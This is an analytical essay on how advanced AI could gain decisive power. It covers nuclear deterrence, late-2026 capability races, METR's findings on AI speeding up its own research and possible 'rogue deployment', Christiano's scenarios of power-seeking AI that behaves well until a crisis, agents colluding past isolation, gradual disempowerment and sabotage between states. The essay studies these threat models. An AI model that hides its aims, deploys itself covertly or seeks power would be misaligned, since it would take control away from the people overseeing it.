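*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* breaks the second condition into parts. Retaliation requires leaders who are able and willing to order it, weapons that survive the first attack, and damage that the attacker cares about. An aggressor could therefore prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, disabling every land-based and submarine-launched missile, or protecting its own population with shelters and missile defences. Any one of these would be enough, but it would have to work almost perfectly, because a few surviving warheads can destroy several cities.

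Kokotajlo's company avoids part of this problem, because nuclear weapons deter attacks by known enemies but are little use against an adviser who gains influence over the people who control them. In a comment on Grace's post, Kokotajlo wrote that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one side and somehow in charge at the end. He compared this with the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men won with the help of local rebels. But an AI that had captured one government would still face the others' missiles, so it would have to capture those governments too or win a nuclear war against them.

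Both routes require a lot of foresight. Heninger and Johnson write that a superintelligence might not do much better than humans at a task if it is so easy that humans are already nearly perfect at it, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can be good at it, like predicting a chaotic system far ahead. Several readers replied that power depends more on steering than on prediction. An expert pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it in the part of the table where the next shot is manageable. Human manipulators also do well enough without a complete model of their victims.

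That reply is convincing for slow influence, where the manipulator can watch what happens and adjust. One reader pointed out that steering a chaotic system requires constant contact with it, so a person who went away for a while might escape the influence. In a disarming first strike, however, the attacker gets no chance to correct a mistake. A machine could therefore be dangerous despite the limits on prediction, but those limits make it less likely that there could be a godlike AI that knows in advance that its plan will work.

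### Leads and speed in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the leading developers were close together, and their order kept changing. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched a new version of its index of general capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, although only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate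 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

How models rank also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but calls it bad at software engineering.

These results support Christiano's view. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model drew level with OpenAI's best after Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a large proprietary model, so a developer can fall well behind and catch up with a single release. But an index of office work, coding and science does not measure the ability to find submarines or capture a government, and a gap in points does not show how many months ahead a developer is.

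Fewer developers are near the front than a long list of models might suggest. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 points, 12 behind the leader. Open-weight means that anyone can download a model's inner numerical settings, but Kimi's developer had not yet released them. The best models that people could download scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader. The gap widened when the tests changed, so it does not show that open developers suddenly slowed down. Part of the reason may be that most of the new index uses private questions or answers, which are harder to train for. The evidence still points to a few companies near the front, which is more concentrated than Christiano's picture of technology spreading everywhere but far from a single winner.

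Public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so a company could be further ahead than its products suggest. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge. Such a deployment would be a small version of the first step in Kokotajlo's story, in which a company's AIs take over the company, but it would still be very far from the story's last step.

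The best evidence for the god scenario concerns AI speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from August to October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that growth in computing power did not explain the change and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. This begins to provide the strong reason that AI Impacts asked for in 2018, but one year of doubled speed does not yet show a feedback loop that is both fast and persistent.

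The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Given these possibilities, the two figures don't establish that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

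Even a real doubling is small compared with the speedup Kokotajlo assumed in his argument, in which technology in general would advance 10 to 100 times faster. How a doubling affects a lead depends on who else speeds up. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year the rival will be eighteen months behind, measured at the rival's own pace. If both double their pace, the rival can reach the leader's original position in three months.

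Hoarding will help decide which of these happens, and there are signs of it. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the transition. So far they have gone quiet only about their methods, and still put new models on sale every few weeks.

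Outsiders might also be late to learn that a lead is growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's November findings cover only Anthropic, so they are much stronger evidence that AI can speed up a developer's research than that one developer will leave the others behind.

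## What can go wrong when several powers have advanced AI

Wulfsohn thought that in the most likely future, several powers would have advanced AI and today's problems would largely remain. He thought a lot about one of these problems, which is that nobody can make countries cooperate. He had examined it in his 2016 essay on friendly AI, by which he meant safe superintelligence used for the benefit of all humanity.

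### What one country can supply and what needs every country

In that essay, Wulfsohn used a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* that sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on.

| Type | Supply depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Defence against asteroids |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Eradicating a disease |
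| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Common standards for measuring time |

Wulfsohn classed the technical work of making a superintelligence safe as a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid. He thought a country that could do either would have good reason to, even if nobody helped. He expected governments to make a substantial attempt at AI safety, provided they were not racing each other.

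Sharing the benefits is harder, because leaders who control a superintelligence could give it values that favour their country or their political allies, or order it to serve them. Preventing this takes restraint from every government that could seize the benefits. Each government will also expect its rivals to try, and that fear can start a race in which governments put speed ahead of safety work. Wulfsohn added that by the time superintelligence was within reach, China and India might have far larger economies than the United States, and mistrust among so many powers could easily undermine restraint.

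A world government could solve the problem, but Wulfsohn thought one was unlikely to exist in time. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. He therefore also looked to the taboo on nuclear weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against a country without them. Wulfsohn attributed this partly to a shared understanding of how terrible nuclear war would be. He reasoned that a similar taboo might form, perhaps with the help of a treaty, if all the powers able to build a superintelligence understood its effects as well as those of nuclear war.

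One weakness of the comparison is that a government can give its AI partisan values quietly, whereas everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

Wulfsohn credits this line of research with helping him fixate less on the god scenario, but the 2016 essay still accepts that an intelligence explosion might let the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, shape the world as they please. That possibility is much of the reason the benefits are worth seizing. If several powers develop advanced AI together, none of them can take everything, although each government could still withhold the gains from most of its own people. The technical problem also becomes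 closer to Barrett's weakest link, because one country's research can still supply the knowledge, but every developer has to apply it.

Even knowledge of how to make AI safe may not spread freely. In their Oxford-led report *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues partly support Wulfsohn's classification, writing that great powers may have enough resources and incentive to supply safety whatever other countries do. But they warn that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a country may not want a rival to have it. A safety technique kept secret protects only the systems of the country that found it, unlike deflecting an asteroid, which protects everyone. They add that calling safety a shared responsibility must not excuse the few companies and states with the most power over it.

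### Many AI systems failing together

A year after Wulfsohn's essay, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described two ways people could lose control to many AI systems at once. Both start with developers failing to make AI try to do what they intend.

In one scenario, the problem is measurement. AI that learns by trial and error is best at goals whose results people can measure quickly, and it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. As such systems take over more of business, policing and lawmaking, the figures improve while the things they once tracked get worse. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complicated for humans to understand, and more AI trained in the same way takes over that job. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

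The other begins with AI systems that want influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has reason to perform well because good work earns it more responsibility, so it behaves like one that only wants to do its job. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack strikes when people depend too heavily on automation to recover from its failure. Many systems now have more to gain from holding power after the collapse than from continuing to cooperate. They don't need a common plan, because the same event changes all their incentives. Each failure adds to the shock, and the remaining systems are too sophisticated to remove. Christiano also imagined a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

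In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that such in-between worlds would not last. He argued that people will use AI systems to align the next ones and undo the damage if the systems are fairly well aligned, and that if people can no longer do this, they will soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that robot armies would take over shortly afterwards, perhaps in about a year, but said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. On Shulman's view, a world of many misaligned systems would soon give way to something much closer to the god scenario. He did allow for one lasting mixture, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan keeps control of its own AI systems.

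### People losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI wants power. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. If AI does the work better, that dependence ends. People then have less income to spend and less leverage from withholding their work, so their votes and purchases have less influence too. Other things these systems reward, such as profit or military strength, increasingly shape them, and the damage spreads from one system to another, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws. In the end, people might be unable to secure even food and shelter.

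Governments now need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out orders they might refuse. States funded by oil need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police, would be in a similar position and have far better surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, taxing those companies to pay everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on the state just as it stopped needing them.

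Competition drives the process at every level, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that does not, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably compete against human-AI teams before they compete against autonomous agents. If those teams win and their work departs from human values, the drift can begin while people still hold all the jobs.

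Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account makes things worse, as if people would not resist. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the union of American screenwriters that fought for rules on AI in 2023. He also expects political systems to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may cope with the shock better than the United States, so he doubts that the same loss would happen everywhere.

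This is a good argument against treating the outcome as inevitable, but it is less convincing as reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think that an automated security force could stop it early and that rivals would overtake countries that held back. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and he expects serious social conflict rather than a smooth decline.

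### General ability from a network of specialists

Tomašev and colleagues' "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that a network of specialised agents, rather than a single general AI, might become able to do almost anything a person can as connections between the agents multiply. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might use a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, although none of them could produce the report alone. Specialised agents are often cheaper than the most capable model, so businesses have a reason to create many of them. Shared technical standards let the agents find and hire each other.

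This could happen suddenly if someone introduces a much better way of distributing tasks, and people might not notice because there would be no single system to test. Agents that are safe alone could still collude or get in each other's way, and it would be hard to say who was responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other pooled their work in the Hugging Face incident.

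*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives another reason to expect networks. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that varied groups explore more possible solutions than any single thinker and are slower to settle on a wrong one, and that this should hold for AI too. They think today's groups of agents do not yet have the right kind of variety.

The hypothesis depends on agents being cheap to connect, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that high costs would keep the network sparse and delay any general ability. They also relied on individual models being weak. In late 2025, most could not reliably finish software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Single models have improved a great deal since then, which reduces the need to combine specialists. A network with thousands of owners, like a market, could also have every human skill without pursuing any goal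 of its own. The danger is greater if most of the agents are copies of one model, since copies can coordinate more easily, but such a network begins to resemble a single powerful AI.

### States that threaten each other's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state that sees a rival close to building a superintelligence. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the superintelligence, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Either way, the state has a reason to sabotage the project, and because each side expects sabotage, neither should try to race ahead. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

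Sabotage could escalate from spying to secretly corrupting an AI's training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile strikes on the buildings, and finally a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because defence is difficult. Data centres above ground cannot withstand modern missiles, and underground ones could take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

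MAIM is in effect a way to enforce the mutual restraint Wulfsohn wanted. He hoped shared fear of superintelligence would support a taboo. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary restraint is implausible, because armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid and nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped.

But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if large projects become resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes will be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training often goes wrong anyway, since this helps to hide sabotage, but a state could also blame an ordinary failure on its rival.

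Belief in the god scenario can therefore do harm even if the scenario is false. States may attack because they believe that one project is about to gain power over all of them. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, fear of being disarmed could make leaders quicker to strike in a crisis.

### Whether the same remedies would work

A commenter on Wulfsohn's 2018 essay claimed that the alternatives call for similar remedies. This is largely true of aligning each AI system. Both of Christiano's stories begin with a failure to align AI systems, and so does one of the two dangers behind MAIM.

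The same comment contains an exception, a question about what would happen if researchers solved alignment and everyone suddenly had a loyal, superintelligent assistant. Its writer asked whether existing institutions would survive or whether people could build new ones fast enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment and that aligning individual systems is not enough. For example, a company's AI could do exactly what the company wanted and still replace the company's workers.

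Alignment also doesn't settle disputes between states. Two governments with perfectly obedient AI can still go to war if each thinks it will win, and Rendall and colleagues expect AI to make such misjudgements more likely. The governments can also still race each other, because holding back makes each one safer only if the other does the same. Better alignment may even help a few people seize AI's benefits for themselves.

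A single, well-governed world authority could deal with many of these problems, which is why some people think a multipolar world would be worse. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked forum readers whether competition in such worlds would destroy more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. The replies were brief opinions. Paolo Bova wrote that most models of technology races show this happening at least in the worst cases, and that rivals may neglect safety even when they bear much of the risk themselves. He noted that concentrated power could also destroy most of the future's value. Another reader thought suffering on an enormous scale was far more likely in a multipolar world. But Ozzie Gooen suggested that reasonable powers could have their AIs negotiate for them, and that the main question was who would be in control.

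The case for a singleton depends heavily on its being well governed. Bostrom observed that people under a bad one would have nowhere to flee and no neighbour to help them. Trying to create a singleton is also dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a US crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation with China. Someone could prefer a good world government to a world of rivals and still oppose any one country's attempt to impose it. Countries could instead build common institutions gradually, as Wulfsohn hoped, but he doubted that this would produce a world government before superintelligence arrived.
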